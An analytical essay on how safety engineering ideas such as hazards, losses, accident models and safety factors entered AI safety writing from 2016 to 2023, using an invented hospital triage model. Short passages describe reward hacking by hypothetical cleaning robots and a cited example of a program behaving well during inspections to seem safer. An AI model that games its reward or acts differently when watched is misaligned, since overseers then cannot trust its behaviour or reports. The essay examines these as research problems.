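# Safety engineering concepts in AI safety writing, 2016–2023

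## Safety engineering and AI safety as separate fields in 2016

Safety engineering is the discipline of keeping dangerous systems, such as aircraft, nuclear reactors and chemical plants, from hurting people. AI safety is a much younger research field that aims to keep artificial intelligence from causing harm its makers did not intend. The two fields had little contact in 2016. Over the next seven years, AI safety authors adopted several ideas from safety engineering, including methods for searching a design for hazards and the safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Some of those authors borrowed little more than a word. To tell these cases apart, readers need to know the narrow meanings engineers give to words such as "hazard" and "failure", which most people use loosely.

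### What safety engineers do

*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a committee report from the US National Academies, gives a standard account of safety engineering. Engineers try to identify every harm a system could cause, estimate how severe and how probable each harm is, and combine the two into a measure of risk. They then change the design, perhaps by adding radar to a vehicle that had only cameras, until the risk falls below a level that society will tolerate. Engineers also divide the permitted risk among subsystems and grade safety functions by "safety integrity level", from 1 to 4. Traffic lights might need level 1, while an aircraft's electronic flight controls might need level 4, which brings more redundancy, more testing and tighter limits on operation. Much of this practice is set out in written standards: IEC 61508 for electronic safety systems in general,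 ISO 26262 for road vehicles, and DO-178C for aviation software.

Safety engineering works very well where it is mature. In 2022 the fatality risk on commercial jets was 0.11 per million flights, so a person could fly every day for about 25,000 years, on average, before being in a fatal accident. Engineers, companies, regulators and the public have to debate what level of risk is tolerable, because it can't be calculated. The tolerable level for the same aircraft differs between commercial and military use.

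The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual for practising engineers, defines a loss as any outcome that stakeholders find unacceptable, usually death or injury, but also a leak of sensitive data or a failed mission. Some industries call this an "accident" or "mishap". A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions outside the system. In a nuclear plant, the release of radioactive material is a hazard. Whether anyone dies also depends on the wind and the distance to the nearest town, which the plant's engineers don't control. The release is still a hazard if the wind happens to carry the material away from people, so the definition directs engineers' attention to what they can change.

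Leveson and Thomas say that a hazard must be a state that nobody ever wants the system to enter, such as a vehicle coming too close to an obstacle. They correct two common mistakes. "Brake failure" describes a component, so it is a possible cause of a hazard rather than a hazard itself. "Aircraft in flight" is not a hazard either, even though an aircraft must be in flight to crash from the air, because an airline needs its aircraft to fly.

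Risk combines how often harm occurs with how severe it is, so one scale can cover both a rare reactor meltdown and an everyday car crash. Authors disagree about how closely to tie safety to risk. *A Review of Accident Modelling Approaches for Complex Critical Sociotechnical Systems* (Qureshi, 2008) quotes the IEC 61508 standard's definition of safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk" of injury or damage to health. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2012) defines safety as the absence of accidents and wants engineers to concentrate on preventing hazards. The difference matters in practice because calculating risk requires probabilities, and Leveson and Thomas argue that software and people do not go wrong at random in the way a corroding pipe can, so those probabilities may not exist.

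### Reliable parts in unsafe systems

Leveson defines a component failure as the component not performing its intended function, as specified by its requirements. Reliability is the probability that a component meets its requirements over a given time and under given conditions. If a driver brakes too late and hits the car in front, the brakes have not failed, because they met their requirements.

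It follows that a system can crash without any failure, and her main example is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which was due to land in 1999. The lander used engines to slow its descent, and its software had to shut them off the moment it touched down. Sensors in the legs signalled touchdown, but they also produced spurious signals when the legs unfolded during the descent, as was expected. The software interpreted these signals as a landing, as its requirements specified, and cut the engines while the craft was still 40 metres above the surface. According to the handbook, the software was perhaps not supposed to be running at that point, but the programmers had started it early to even out the load on the processor. The legs and software both worked as specified, so making either more reliable would not have prevented the crash.

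Human operators can also be unreliable but safe. An operator who departs from the written procedure is by definition unreliable, but if the procedure is wrong for the circumstances, departing from it may prevent an accident. Leveson notes that engineers know many such cases. At Three Mile Island, the US nuclear plant where a reactor partially melted down in 1979, the operators contributed to the accident by following their training. Machines can also be unreliable but safe if their designers ensure that they fail into a harmless state.

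Sometimes the two properties conflict. A stronger pressure tank bursts less often, but when it does burst, the pressure is higher and the damage is greater.

Leveson and Thomas would accept a version of the objection that whoever wrote the lander's requirements failed, since they trace such losses to flaws in the engineering process. They criticize the method of going through a design part by part and asking how each part might break, because it will not find a fault in how two working parts interact. This criticism seems right whatever one thinks of the alternative method they recommend, and accepting it does not require believing that component failures no longer matter.

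### Three families of accident model

An accident model is a general account of how accidents come about. Investigators often hold one without ever stating it, according to *What is Your Accident Model?*, a chapter in a field guide for people who investigate failures, and it decides where they look for causes. Qureshi sorts the models into three families:

- In chain-of-events models, which he traces to Heinrich's domino theory of the 1940s, one event sets off the next until the last of them does the damage.
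- In layered-defence models, which date from the 1980s and include James Reason's Swiss cheese model, an accident happens when weaknesses in several safeguards, some of them long hidden, coincide.
- In system-control models, such as Leveson's STAMP, accidents arise from interactions across a whole system of machines, people and organisations that nobody has kept within safe limits.

Qureshi calls these families sequential, epidemiological and systemic, and OSHwiki, the reference site of the European Union's workplace safety agency, uses the same division. Leveson and Thomas regard the domino and Swiss cheese models as essentially the same, a sequence of failures with or without barriers in between, which would leave only two families. If they are right, an AI author who switches from the domino model to the Swiss cheese model has made a smaller change than it appears.

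The newest family of accident models is not the right choice for every job. Qureshi acknowledges that chain-of-events models work well for broken components and human errors in relatively simple systems, and most of the standard engineering techniques, such as failure modes and effects analysis (a table of how each part can fail and with what effect), are based on them. For minor workplace accidents, OSHwiki describes simple techniques that take a couple of hours and need no specialist, whereas STAMP requires training. Whether the extra effort is worthwhile depends on how much of the danger comes from interactions, which may be a good deal for a learned model in a busy workplace.

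### An invented hospital

In a hypothetical hospital, the emergency department uses a learned model to rank waiting patients by urgency. A learned model gets its rules from statistical patterns in past records rather than from a programmer. A nurse sees the ranking and can override it. The vendor retrains the model every month on new records.

The loss is a patient dying or suffering lasting harm while waiting. The hazard is a patient in urgent need waiting longer than is safe. This hazard is a state of the whole department, and whether it leads to a loss depends partly on how fast the patient's illness progresses, which is outside the hospital's control. A wrong ranking has the same role as the failed brake, as a possible cause of the hazard. A failure would be something like a server crash, or the model's accuracy falling below the level in the vendor's contract.

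Patients can also be harmed when nothing fails. Suppose the vendor trained and tested the triage model on complete records, and it is as accurate on them as the contract requires. Patients who come by ambulance often reach the department before their records do. The model treats the blank fields as normal readings and ranks these patients low. The nurse is instructed to override the ranking whenever she sees a reason to, but the screen does not show which fields were blank, so she sees none. A man with internal bleeding is placed eleventh in the queue even though the model, the nurse and everything else met the specification. By contrast, a model that crashes twice a day and leaves the nurse with a blank screen and the old paper triage form is unreliable, but it may well be safe as long as there are enough nurses.

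The monthly retraining causes a different problem. Winfield (2017), in *Part 1: Autonomous Systems and Safety*, pointed out that the usual methods of safety assurance assume a system will never change after certification. Learning changes the system and so invalidates the certificate, which he thought was a very good reason why aircraft autopilots do not learn. The hospital's model is a milder case than one that learns continuously, because it stays fixed for a month at a time and the hospital could in principle test each version before using it. But the hospital cannot assume that last month's test results still hold. Another concern is feedback, because the ranking influences who gets treated first, the treatment influences the records, and the vendor trains the next version on those records.

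The example is invented but plausible. A technical report by John Thomas, Nancy Leveson and two colleagues examines health software at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, including systems that support clinical decisions. MIT PSAS, a system safety group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, lists the report among its publications.

### Who wrote about what in 2016

In 2016, two main groups wrote about AI safety. The first was machine learning researchers. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) described five problems that its six authors considered ready for experiments, including how to keep a cleaning robot from knocking over a vase because it can clean faster that way. The six worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. The second group worried about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and was based mainly at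 the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California. Amodei and colleagues called this group the "futurist community" and found MIRI's work more philosophical than their own.

The two groups had some ties. One of the six authors, Paul Christiano, had support from a grant programme of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology. Policymakers in Washington also heard both kinds of concern. The White House science office held a workshop on safety and control for AI in June 2016 and asked the public for information, and MIRI sent a submission. The National Science and Technology Council published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) in October. In *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), MIRI welcomed the council's recommendation to invest in research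 on longer-term capabilities.

Engineers of safety-critical software worked in a separate field from AI safety researchers. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016) includes a survey of neighbouring communities, which praises researchers on "cyber-physical systems" for formally verifying the US aircraft collision avoidance system, that is, proving mathematically that it behaves as it should. The paper adds that this work had not focused much on modern machine learning, where such proofs are often infeasible. It also notes that harmful and unexpected results occur in almost any engineering discipline, but its survey has no entry for hazard analysis, accident models or safety cases.

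Safety engineers had their own literature on neural networks. In April 2017, a contributor to the thread *Validating AI driven systems* on a system safety mailing list at Bielefeld University pointed to a 2009 paper by John Rushby on assurance for neural networks that adapt in use, a 2010 conference paper on verifying neural networks, and a Boeing test aircraft whose software adapted its own controls in flight. People in the two fields also had different training. Qureshi earned a degree in electronics and telecommunications and a doctorate in systems science, then worked on rail transport, real-time software and avionics.

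The acknowledgements also suggest that the fields were separate. Leveson and Thomas thank readers at Ford, Boeing, Embraer, FedEx and the US Air Force. Amodei and colleagues thank, among others, Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI, Shane Legg of DeepMind and the philosopher Toby Ord. No name is on both lists. This is thin evidence, since it compares one paper with one handbook for practitioners published two years later. Dobbe (2022) looked more broadly at the literature and policy proposals on AI systems, and wrote in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* that the lessons of system safety "have yet to be absorbed". He was arguing for those lessons, so he had a stake in finding them missing, but he was writing more than five years after the period began.

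### Degrees of adoption

The period ends in late 2023 with the first frontier safety frameworks, policies in which AI developers tie their safeguards to the dangerous capabilities of their most advanced models. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December with the first version of its Preparedness Framework.

Between 2016 and 2023, an AI safety author could adopt an idea from safety engineering to one of three degrees, by naming it, explaining it correctly, or using it to analyze a real system. For example, someone who writes that triage models pose "serious hazards" has named the idea of a hazard. Someone who adds that the hazard is a state of the whole emergency department, and that a wrong ranking is only a possible cause, has explained it. To apply it, an analyst would have to go to a real emergency department, not an invented one,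 list the states that its staff must prevent, and trace each of them to the losses it could lead to.

The scale is crude. A careless hazard analysis of a real system still counts as application, and an author with a different purpose may have good reason to stop at a mention. The scale can also miss researchers who reach a similar concern without drawing on safety engineering. For example, one of the five problems Amodei and colleagues listed was how a system behaves when its inputs differ from its training data. Asking the hospital's vendor about this might have revealed what happens to ambulance patients with blank records, even if the person asking had never heard of hazard analysis.

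## What "accident" meant in the first machine learning safety agendas

Amodei and colleagues treated "AI safety" as a popular name for reducing the risk of accidents in machine learning. Much of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* therefore depends on what they meant by an accident. In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, the June 2016 post announcing the paper, Olah complained that most earlier discussion had been "very hypothetical and speculative" and called for AI systems that "operate safely and reliably". Engineers distinguish safety from reliability because a system such as a Mars lander can crash even when every part works.

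### Three definitions of an accident

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gives three definitions of "accident" that cover different events. The abstract defines an accident as "unintended and harmful behavior" that can result when people design a practical AI system badly. The introduction's definition is narrower, since the harm must come from a wrong objective function (the formula that scores a system's performance and that training tries to maximize), carelessness about the learning process, or some other error in implementing machine learning. The second section has the widest definition, in which a designer had a task in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system "produced harmful and unexpected results".

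A safety engineer would call the unacceptable outcome a "loss" and the system state that can lead to it a "hazard". Neither term matches "accident" as Amodei and colleagues used it.

"Unintended" excludes harm that somebody foresaw or wanted. Suppose the managers of the hypothetical hospital knew that the triage model ranked patients too low if they spoke little English, and bought it anyway. If one of those patients died waiting, an engineer would record a loss, a term that can cover harm involving fairness, privacy, security or abuse. Amodei and colleagues would not class the death as an accident, since they list those four as separate problems that other researchers study.

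"Harmful" does not specify who judges the harm. In the widest version, the standard is what the designer had in mind, whereas losses depend on what patients, nurses and other stakeholders will not accept. The word also covers harms too small to count as losses. If a cleaning robot breaks one cheap vase a year, it has had an accident in this sense, but the office manager may accept the breakage in exchange for clean floors.

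An engineer would count a triage model's behavior, such as ranking a patient too low, only as a possible cause of the hazard, which is the patient's long wait. Engineers separate causes from hazards, which are states, and losses, which are outcomes, so that they can intervene between them, for instance by adding nurses who check on everyone in the queue. Using "accident" for all three makes it harder to see where such a safeguard would go.

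The last clause, about poor design or machine learning errors, makes the cause part of the definition, although whether something is a loss does not depend on its cause. The case of the man with internal bleeding, whom the model placed eleventh because his records had not arrived, fits the widest definition. It also fits the narrow one, because the vendor trained the model only on complete records. But the narrow definition leaves out the screen that hid the blank fields from the nurse, because that involved no machine learning error. An investigator using the narrow definition might correct the training data and leave the screen as it was.

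The narrow definition still has some merit because it gives machine learning researchers a starting point. Engineers need a separate accident model for that, since the definition of a loss doesn't provide one.

### The five problems and the cleaning robot

Amodei and colleagues sorted safety problems by where in the design process something went wrong, and illustrated each with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

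- The designer may choose the wrong objective. This produces negative side effects, such as the broken vase, and reward hacking, in which the system scores well by defeating the purpose of the score. If the robot earns reward for seeing no messes, it might switch off its own vision.
- The designer may know a good result on sight but be unable to check often enough, a problem that the paper calls scalable oversight. The robot should throw out sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, but it can't ask the staff about every object.
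- The objective may be right while the learning goes wrong. A robot that experiments with mopping might put a wet mop in an electrical socket, which is a failure of safe exploration. With distributional shift, the robot meets conditions unlike its training, and might, for example, wash an office pet with soap.

This sorting works as an accident model, though the paper doesn't call it one. An investigator using it would examine the designer's choice of objective, the supervision and the training data, but not staffing, maintenance or regulation. Dobbe later cited the paper as an example of work that concentrates on the technical parts of an AI system, a criticism he and Deborah Raji had already made in 2020.

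The hospital example shows a drawback of this focus. Amodei and colleagues wrote that systems which only give recommendations to people "typically have relatively limited potential to cause harm". The triage model only gives recommendations, but whether the nurse catches its mistakes depends on her screen, her instructions and how busy she is, none of which is a property of the model. However, Amodei and colleagues also warned of a medical classifier so confident in a wrong diagnosis that nobody flags the case for human inspection, which is nearly what happened to the man with internal bleeding.

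The paper's discussion of distributional shift fits his case even more closely. Let x be the record the model receives about a patient and y the patient's real urgency. The training data follow one probability distribution, p, and the patients who arrive at the hospital follow another, q. A common remedy assumes covariate shift, meaning that the mix of patients changes while the relation between record and urgency stays the same, so that p(y|x) = q(y|x). The vendor can then weight each training example by q(x)/p(x), which gives more influence to the kinds of patient that are more common at the hospital than in the training data. The method becomes unreliable when p and q differ greatly, because the variance of the estimate becomes very large or even infinite.

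Amodei and colleagues also worried that the covariate shift assumption cannot be tested, so a system that relies on it may fail silently. In the hospital the assumption is false. The model treats blank fields as normal readings, so a man who is bleeding internally and a man with a sprained wrist can have the same input x. A record that meant "not urgent" in training may now mean only that the patient arrived before the paperwork. Reweighting the examples cannot fix this, but examining how records reach the model might.

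*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* came closest to the engineer's idea of a hazard in its discussion of remedies for side effects. One remedy is to penalize the robot for any difference between the present state of the room and its initial state, but then the robot would also resist changes that other people make. Another is to compare the room with how it would have been if the robot had done nothing, but "doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot that is already carrying a heavy box. The paper also suggested penalizing influence. For instance, a cleaning robot with a full bucket should stay out of a room of delicate electronics even if it doesn't plan to mop there. An engineer would recognize the bucket's presence in that room as a hazard, or something very like one, because it is a state to avoid whether or not anything gets wet.

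Amodei and colleagues wanted a general measure of influence, so that designers would not have to list every such state. They considered "empowerment", which measures how much information an agent's actions carry about its future state, but found that it measures influence incorrectly. A button that cuts the power to a million homes counts for only one bit, because the agent can only press it or not.

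"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sought a general measure because programmers cannot always list every failure in advance. They can give a robot helicopter a fixed rule for avoiding the ground, but an agent that runs a power grid could fail in too many ways for anyone to write a rule against each. This is a good argument against listing behaviors. It is a weaker argument against listing hazards, since thousands of different behaviors may all lead to the same hazard, such as an overloaded grid. The paper did not consider listing hazards. It did say that progress on side effects would not replace careful thought by designers about the individual failure modes of each system, but it cited none of engineers' methods for doing this.

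None of the 170 references in their bibliography is to Leveson, to James Reason, who devised the Swiss cheese model, or to Charles Perrow, the sociologist who coined the term "normal accident". The bibliography also omits Kush Varshney, who was trying to define safety for machine learning in engineering terms at about the same time. It does include plenty of engineering research, such as papers on control theory, on detecting changes in signals, and on reachability analysis, which the authors describe as a way to ensure that a system can always get back to a safe region.

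"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" comes closest to safety engineering in its paragraph on cyber-physical systems, which praises the formal verification of aircraft collision avoidance. Formal verification shows that a design meets its specification. It is poorly suited to catching faults like the Mars lander's, because the lander's software met its specification. Some of the paper's six authors may have read more widely in safety engineering than its bibliography shows.

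### Is a wrong objective a flawed requirement?

Amodei and colleagues arguably reached a central finding of system safety without using its methods, so they may not have needed the missing references. The lander crashed because its software followed requirements that were wrong. An objective function specifies what a learning system should achieve, so a wrong objective is also a flawed requirement, and a system can satisfy it perfectly and still do harm.

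"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" says that a wrong objective leads to harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data", much like a crash in which no part fails. The paper also declines to blame individual designers. It argues that bad objectives appear in so many fields that it is more useful to look for general causes, such as sensors that show a robot only part of the office. Dobbe reports that Leveson similarly attributes operators' errors to the environment in which they work.

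Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) had already made the connection to software engineering in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, which first appeared in *AI Magazine* in 2015. They distinguished verification ("Did I build the system right?") from validity ("Did I build the right system?"). A verification theorem has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behavior satisfies requirements ψ". A system with such a proof can still do harm if φ is false in the real world or ψ is the wrong requirement. In their example of a wrong ψ, a robot vacuum cleaner is told to clean up as much dirt as possible, when the requirement should have been a clean floor, so it empties its container onto the floor and cleans up the same dirt again.

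In the hospital case, φ was false because the vendor assumed complete records. The lander fits either description. Its engineers either assumed that a signal from the legs meant contact with the ground, or wrote a requirement that omitted the need for the software to ignore early signals.

Russell and colleagues noted that people who verify software commonly find correct specifications harder to write than correct code. They added that nobody can verify the specification itself, because there is no separate formal statement of what is "desirable" to check it against. Amodei and colleagues cited this article and Percy Liang's 2015 talk "On the Elusiveness of a Specification for AI". They therefore had earlier work to draw on, even if they had not read Leveson, and probably took the idea from software verification, where it was already common.

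The main objection to the argument is that a reward function, the form an objective takes when a system learns by trial and error, is not a requirements document. A requirement can be absolute, such as that the screen must mark every blank field, but a reward function adds everything up into one number, so a robot may break the vase if the reward for saving time exceeds the penalty. Dobbe makes the related complaint that an objective function tends to absorb many dangerous scenarios without anyone spelling them out.

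The two also differ in what happens to a mistake. A programmer who reads a strange requirement can ask about it, but a learning system will exploit any flaw in its reward function that raises its score. Amodei and colleagues describe this relationship as adversarial. The lander's software, by contrast, was not searching for flaws to exploit. Their example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target, is a designer who notices that a robot cleans more when it uses more bleach and rewards it for using bleach. Bleach use was an accurate measure of cleaning until it was rewarded, but the robot then pours bleach down the drain to earn more reward.

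A reward function also covers less than a system's requirements do. Requirements for the triage system would cover the nurse's screen, her training and the arrival of records, and even a perfect reward function for the model would not address any of these.

The objection shows that the two are not the same thing, but they are alike in an important way, because in both cases people get what they specified and not what they needed. On reward hacking, the machine learning researchers had gone further than the lander example, since they described systems that actively find the flaw in their instructions. But they had no procedure for finding a missing requirement before the accident. In system safety, analysts identify hazards and turn each one into a constraint on how people design or operate the system. Amodei and colleagues instead proposed training techniques and small experiments, such as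 a simulated room in which an agent has to move a block without hitting any vases, with the obstacles rearranged on every attempt.

### "Safety engineering" in the neighboring agendas

Some earlier authors did use the engineers' vocabulary. *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yampolskiy and Fox, 2014), first published online in the journal *Topoi* in August 2012, proposed a new field called "AI Safety Engineering". The field's main task would be to build machines that share human values and keep those values as they redesign themselves. Ideally, each generation would prove its safety to outside examiners. In an interview with MIRI, Yampolskiy contrasted this with machine ethics, which he described as an attempt to build an artificial ethicist. The article discusses sealed hardware and AI research review boards modeled on those in medicine, but it contains no hazard analysis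 or safety cases and cites no work by Leveson, Reason or Perrow.

Yampolskiy and Fox contradict system safety on one point. They wrote that "simple constraints on behavior have no value" against machines smarter than people, which could get around them. In STAMP, Leveson's accident model, accidents result from inadequate enforcement of safety constraints. The conflict is partly verbal, because an engineer's constraints can also apply to a design, as in "the system's goals must not change." But the worry that a machine will try to get around its constraints does not arise with equipment such as a pressure tank.

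Soares (2016), in *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory*, defined safety engineering as the art of making sure that an engineered system is acceptably safe. In his example of a Moon rocket, safety engineers choose materials that can survive the launch with a margin to spare, and they design escape systems and life support. Alignment theory, which he and his colleagues at MIRI worked on, is about how to aim the rocket. For AI, he said safety engineering includes making software easier to inspect, making it fail gracefully, and setting up early warning systems. He acknowledged in a footnote that Yampolskiy used the term differently.

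Soares's explanation is correct but incomplete, because his division limits safety engineering to strong parts and backup systems. The Mars lander had strong parts, but its engineers had given it faulty instructions, a problem closer to what Soares called alignment. He also described safety engineering as an integral part of engineering "rather than a separate discipline". This is reasonable advice for AI developers, who might otherwise leave safety to a committee, but it ignores the discipline's own methods and standards.

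Before 2016, AI safety writing came closest to safety engineering in a blog post by MIRI (2014), which separated "verification-directed" research from "requirements-directed" research. The post warned that verification cannot establish that a system is safe if its builders poorly understand what kind of system they want. This was almost the full requirements argument, two years before *Concrete Problems*. The post also quoted a 2012 paper on Air Force flight systems that mentions hazard analysis, and cited John Rushby on safety cases, though only in a parenthesis. Its example of an "AGI-specific hazard" was a program that behaves well during inspections in order to look safer than it is. By Leveson's definition, this would be a possible cause of a hazard rather than a hazard itself, though an analyst used to aircraft might never think to list it.

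Other documents from the period mention engineering without discussing it in detail. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, a longer companion to the article by Russell and colleagues, suggests that software engineering methods and standards may be the best way to gain confidence in large AI systems. Jacob Steinhardt's 2015 post *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems*, which Amodei and colleagues credit as an inspiration, has separate sections on "ordinary" and "extraordinary" engineering. In October 2016, Yampolskiy and Spellchecker compiled a timeline of reported AI failures in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*. Safety engineers also collect real failures, but Yampolskiy and Spellchecker looked to cybersecurity for ideas on how to prevent them.

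The word "hazard" had become much more prominent by the time *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) set out a new research agenda. Two of its co-authors, Steinhardt and John Schulman, had also worked on *Concrete Problems*. The 2016 paper had sorted problems by the designer's mistake, but three of the four problems in the new agenda concern hazards: withstanding them, identifying them, and reducing them in deployment. The fourth is steering machine learning systems, or alignment. The meaning of "hazard" had also shifted. In the new agenda, a hazard can be something outside the model that it has to "withstand", such as an unusual input, whereas Leveson's hazard is a state of the system itself, which the engineer has to keep the system out of.

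## Safety as the reduction of risk and uncertainty

Varshney's *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016) defined safety as reducing both the risk and the uncertainty of harmful events. He took this definition, and four general strategies for making things safer, from philosophers who study engineering practice. The paper appeared five months before *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and Varshney knew of no earlier work that analyzed machine learning with a precise definition of safety.

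### Harm, risk and uncertainty

Under this definition, every outcome of a system has a cost, such as a level of illness, and an undesired outcome is a harm only if its cost exceeds some threshold. A vase broken by a cleaning robot is therefore not a safety matter for Varshney, though Amodei and colleagues would call it an accident. Risk is the expected cost of harm, which an analyst can calculate if the probabilities are known. Under epistemic uncertainty, the analyst doesn't know the probabilities because they lack information that could be obtained in principle but perhaps not in practice.

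In *Safe Design*, Hansson (2006) compares risk to betting at roulette and uncertainty to choosing between two dinner parties. He thinks almost all real decisions are more like choosing between the dinner parties. For example, some drivers respond to better brakes by driving faster, and the brakes' designers can't meaningfully quantify that in advance.

Hansson imagines a shipbuilder whose risk analysis shows that a new ship will almost certainly not sink, so lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars per life saved. He argues that a good engineer should include the lifeboats anyway, because the analysis may be wrong. An engineer who wanted only to minimize calculated risk would have to spend the money elsewhere.

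Leveson and Thomas also distrust probability estimates for software and human behavior, and they focus on hazards instead. Varshney still calculates risk but aims to reduce uncertainty as well.

### Why a low average error is not enough

Let x again be a patient's record and y the patient's urgency. A model h predicts y from the features in x, and a loss function L scores each prediction, often by the squared error (h(x) − y)². The model's risk is its expected loss:

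R(h) = E[L(h(X), Y)] = ∫∫ L(h(x), y) f(x, y) dy dx

Here f is the joint probability density of records and urgencies. Nobody knows f, so developers use m training examples and look for the model with the lowest average loss on them, called the empirical risk:

R_emp(h) = (1/m) Σ L(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

If the training examples are drawn from the distribution f, the empirical risk approaches the true risk as the number of examples, m, grows. Varshney accepts that minimizing empirical risk deals well with risk, but gives four reasons why it does not ensure safety.

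One source of uncertainty is distributional shift, as with the hospital's ambulance patients. Varshney notes that developers may be unable to find out which distribution their training examples came from, in which case they cannot reweight them.

Some cases are so rare that the training set contains nothing like them, even when it comes from the right distribution. The prediction then depends entirely on the model's inductive bias, the assumptions its design imposes where data are missing.

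A third difficulty is that many systems make only a few important predictions. If a triage model has a 2% error rate overall but misses one of the ten heart attacks at a small hospital in a year, its error rate on those patients is 10%. The hospital can therefore infer little about how the model will perform on its few critical cases from an error rate averaged over many patients.

The loss function measures prediction error, not harm to people. Underrating a patient's urgency by one level adds the same squared error for a newborn as for a healthy adult, although the newborn may be in much more danger.

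Varshney thought these problems mattered mainly in what he called Type A applications, such as medical diagnosis, loan approval and prison sentencing. In Type B applications, such as choosing the top news story on a web page, mistakes do little harm and developers can test on millions of clicks, so minimizing average error is enough. This division depends heavily on where one sets the threshold for harm. In a follow-up paper, Varshney and a co-author judge that the harm from an advertising system showing someone worse-paid jobs is too delayed and hypothetical to be a safety issue. Leveson and Thomas would leave that decision to the stakeholders, who might well disagree.

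### The four borrowed strategies

In *Principles of engineering safety*, Möller and Hansson (2008) listed 24 principles from the engineering literature and sorted them into four categories: inherently safe design, safety reserves, safe fail and procedural safeguards. Varshney looked for a machine learning version of each category.

**Inherently safe design** removes a hazard instead of controlling it. An airship without hydrogen needs no equipment to prevent a hydrogen fire. Varshney worried that complex models learn quirks of the training data that will not hold later. He recommended using interpretable models, so that people can find and remove these quirks, and excluding features that do not cause the outcome. He accepted that this might reduce accuracy on data resembling the training set.

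**Safety reserves** are capacity beyond what designers expect to need, such as added strength in a bridge. Varshney expresses them as a pair of formulas.

**Safe fail** means that a system stays safe when it stops doing its job, like a train that brakes when the driver lets go of the handle. Similarly, a model with a "reject option" can decline to predict and pass the case to a person. Models usually do this near the decision boundary, which separates one predicted class from another. Varshney pointed out that where there are no training examples, inductive bias alone may determine the boundary, so distance from it is a poor measure of confidence. He advised sending rare combinations of features straight to a person. This rule could have saved the man with internal bleeding if the software had flagged his blank fields as unusual.

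**Procedural safeguards** are measures outside the system's core function, such as audits, training and posted warnings. Varshney added to this list software that guides people through choosing training data and setting up tests, and publishing code and data so that outsiders can inspect them. His examples mostly concern people who build or configure a model, and might not have led anyone to improve the nurse's screen.

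### Safety factors and safety margins

A safety factor is the largest load a structure can bear without failing, divided by the load it was designed for. A bridge with a factor of 2 can carry twice the greatest load engineers expect. A safety margin is a difference rather than a ratio, such as the minimum distance between aircraft.

For machine learning, Varshney used θ to stand for whatever the developers do not know, such as which patients will arrive. R*(θ) is the lowest risk any available model could achieve if they did know it. Developers should then choose the model h that minimizes one of these quantities, or at least keep it below a limit:

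- safety factor: max over θ of R(h, θ) / R*(θ)
- safety margin: max over θ of [R(h, θ) − R*(θ)]

A hospital might have to choose between two triage models without knowing whether most of its patients will walk in with complete records or arrive by ambulance with incomplete ones.

| | Risk, mostly walk-in | Risk, mostly ambulance | Worst ratio | Worst difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.05 | 0.40 | 4 | 0.30 |
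| Model B | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2 | 0.05 |
| Best achievable | 0.05 | 0.10 | | |

Model A has the lowest achievable risk for walk-in patients but four times the lowest achievable risk for ambulance patients. Model B has at most twice the lowest achievable risk for either group, so both formulas favor B. A would have the lower expected risk if walk-in patients were more than five times as likely as ambulance patients, but the reserve is meant for managers who do not know whether that is true.

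Comparing each model's risk with the best achievable risk can change which model is chosen. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, call this difference "regret". In one of their examples, a learner must estimate the average of data that come either from a source that always produces 0.1 or from a fair coin that produces 0 or 1. The candidate estimates are 0.3 and 0.6. The estimate 0.3 has an expected squared error of 0.04 on the constant source and 0.29 on the coin, while 0.6 has errors of 0.25 and 0.26. The estimate 0.6 therefore has the smaller worst-case error, but only because the coin's noise adds error to any estimate. After subtracting the lower of the two errors for each source, the worst regret is 0.03 for 0.3 and 0.21 for 0.6. Agarwal and Zhang also constructed a case in which minimizing regret gives the arguably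 worse model.

Varshney's formulas differ from a bridge's safety factor because they measure how far a model is from the best possible model, not how far it is from causing harm. If no model could do better than 0.40 on ambulance patients, model A would have a perfect ratio of 1 in both columns and still be dangerous.

Safety factors can also protect against failures that nobody predicted. According to Hansson, engineers use them to cover five sources of failure, including unknown failure mechanisms and human error in the design. Extra steel, for example, can help against an unexpected overload. The formulas, by contrast, cover only the values of θ that somebody thought to include, so a vendor who never considered missing records would get no protection against them.

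Varshney also proposed a safety factor for fairness, the ratio of harm in a protected group to harm in everyone else. His first paper set a minimum of 4/5, which would not stop the protected group from suffering much more harm. The follow-up replaced it with a maximum of 5/4. Both versions add up the harm in each group without dividing by the group's size, so if a tenth of patients belonged to the protected group, the 5/4 maximum would allow each of them more than eleven times the risk of other patients.

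### From definition to real cases

*On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) goes beyond explaining the framework and applies it to real projects. One project predicted which IBM employees would resign within six months. The team insisted on readable rules and could see from them that the model was relying on a temporary pattern, created by contracts that required staff from a company IBM had acquired to stay for a fixed time. The team also had a person handle unusual cases, such as that of an employee in Australia who had gone 17 years without a promotion. These are good uses of the strategies, although a wrong prediction about who will resign hardly counts as a safety matter by Varshney's own threshold.

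Another project concerned loans for solar panels in rural India. Using applicants' surnames improved accuracy by a couple of percentage points but made the decisions less fair, because surnames also indicated religion and caste. Removing the surnames was not enough, since other features could carry the same information.

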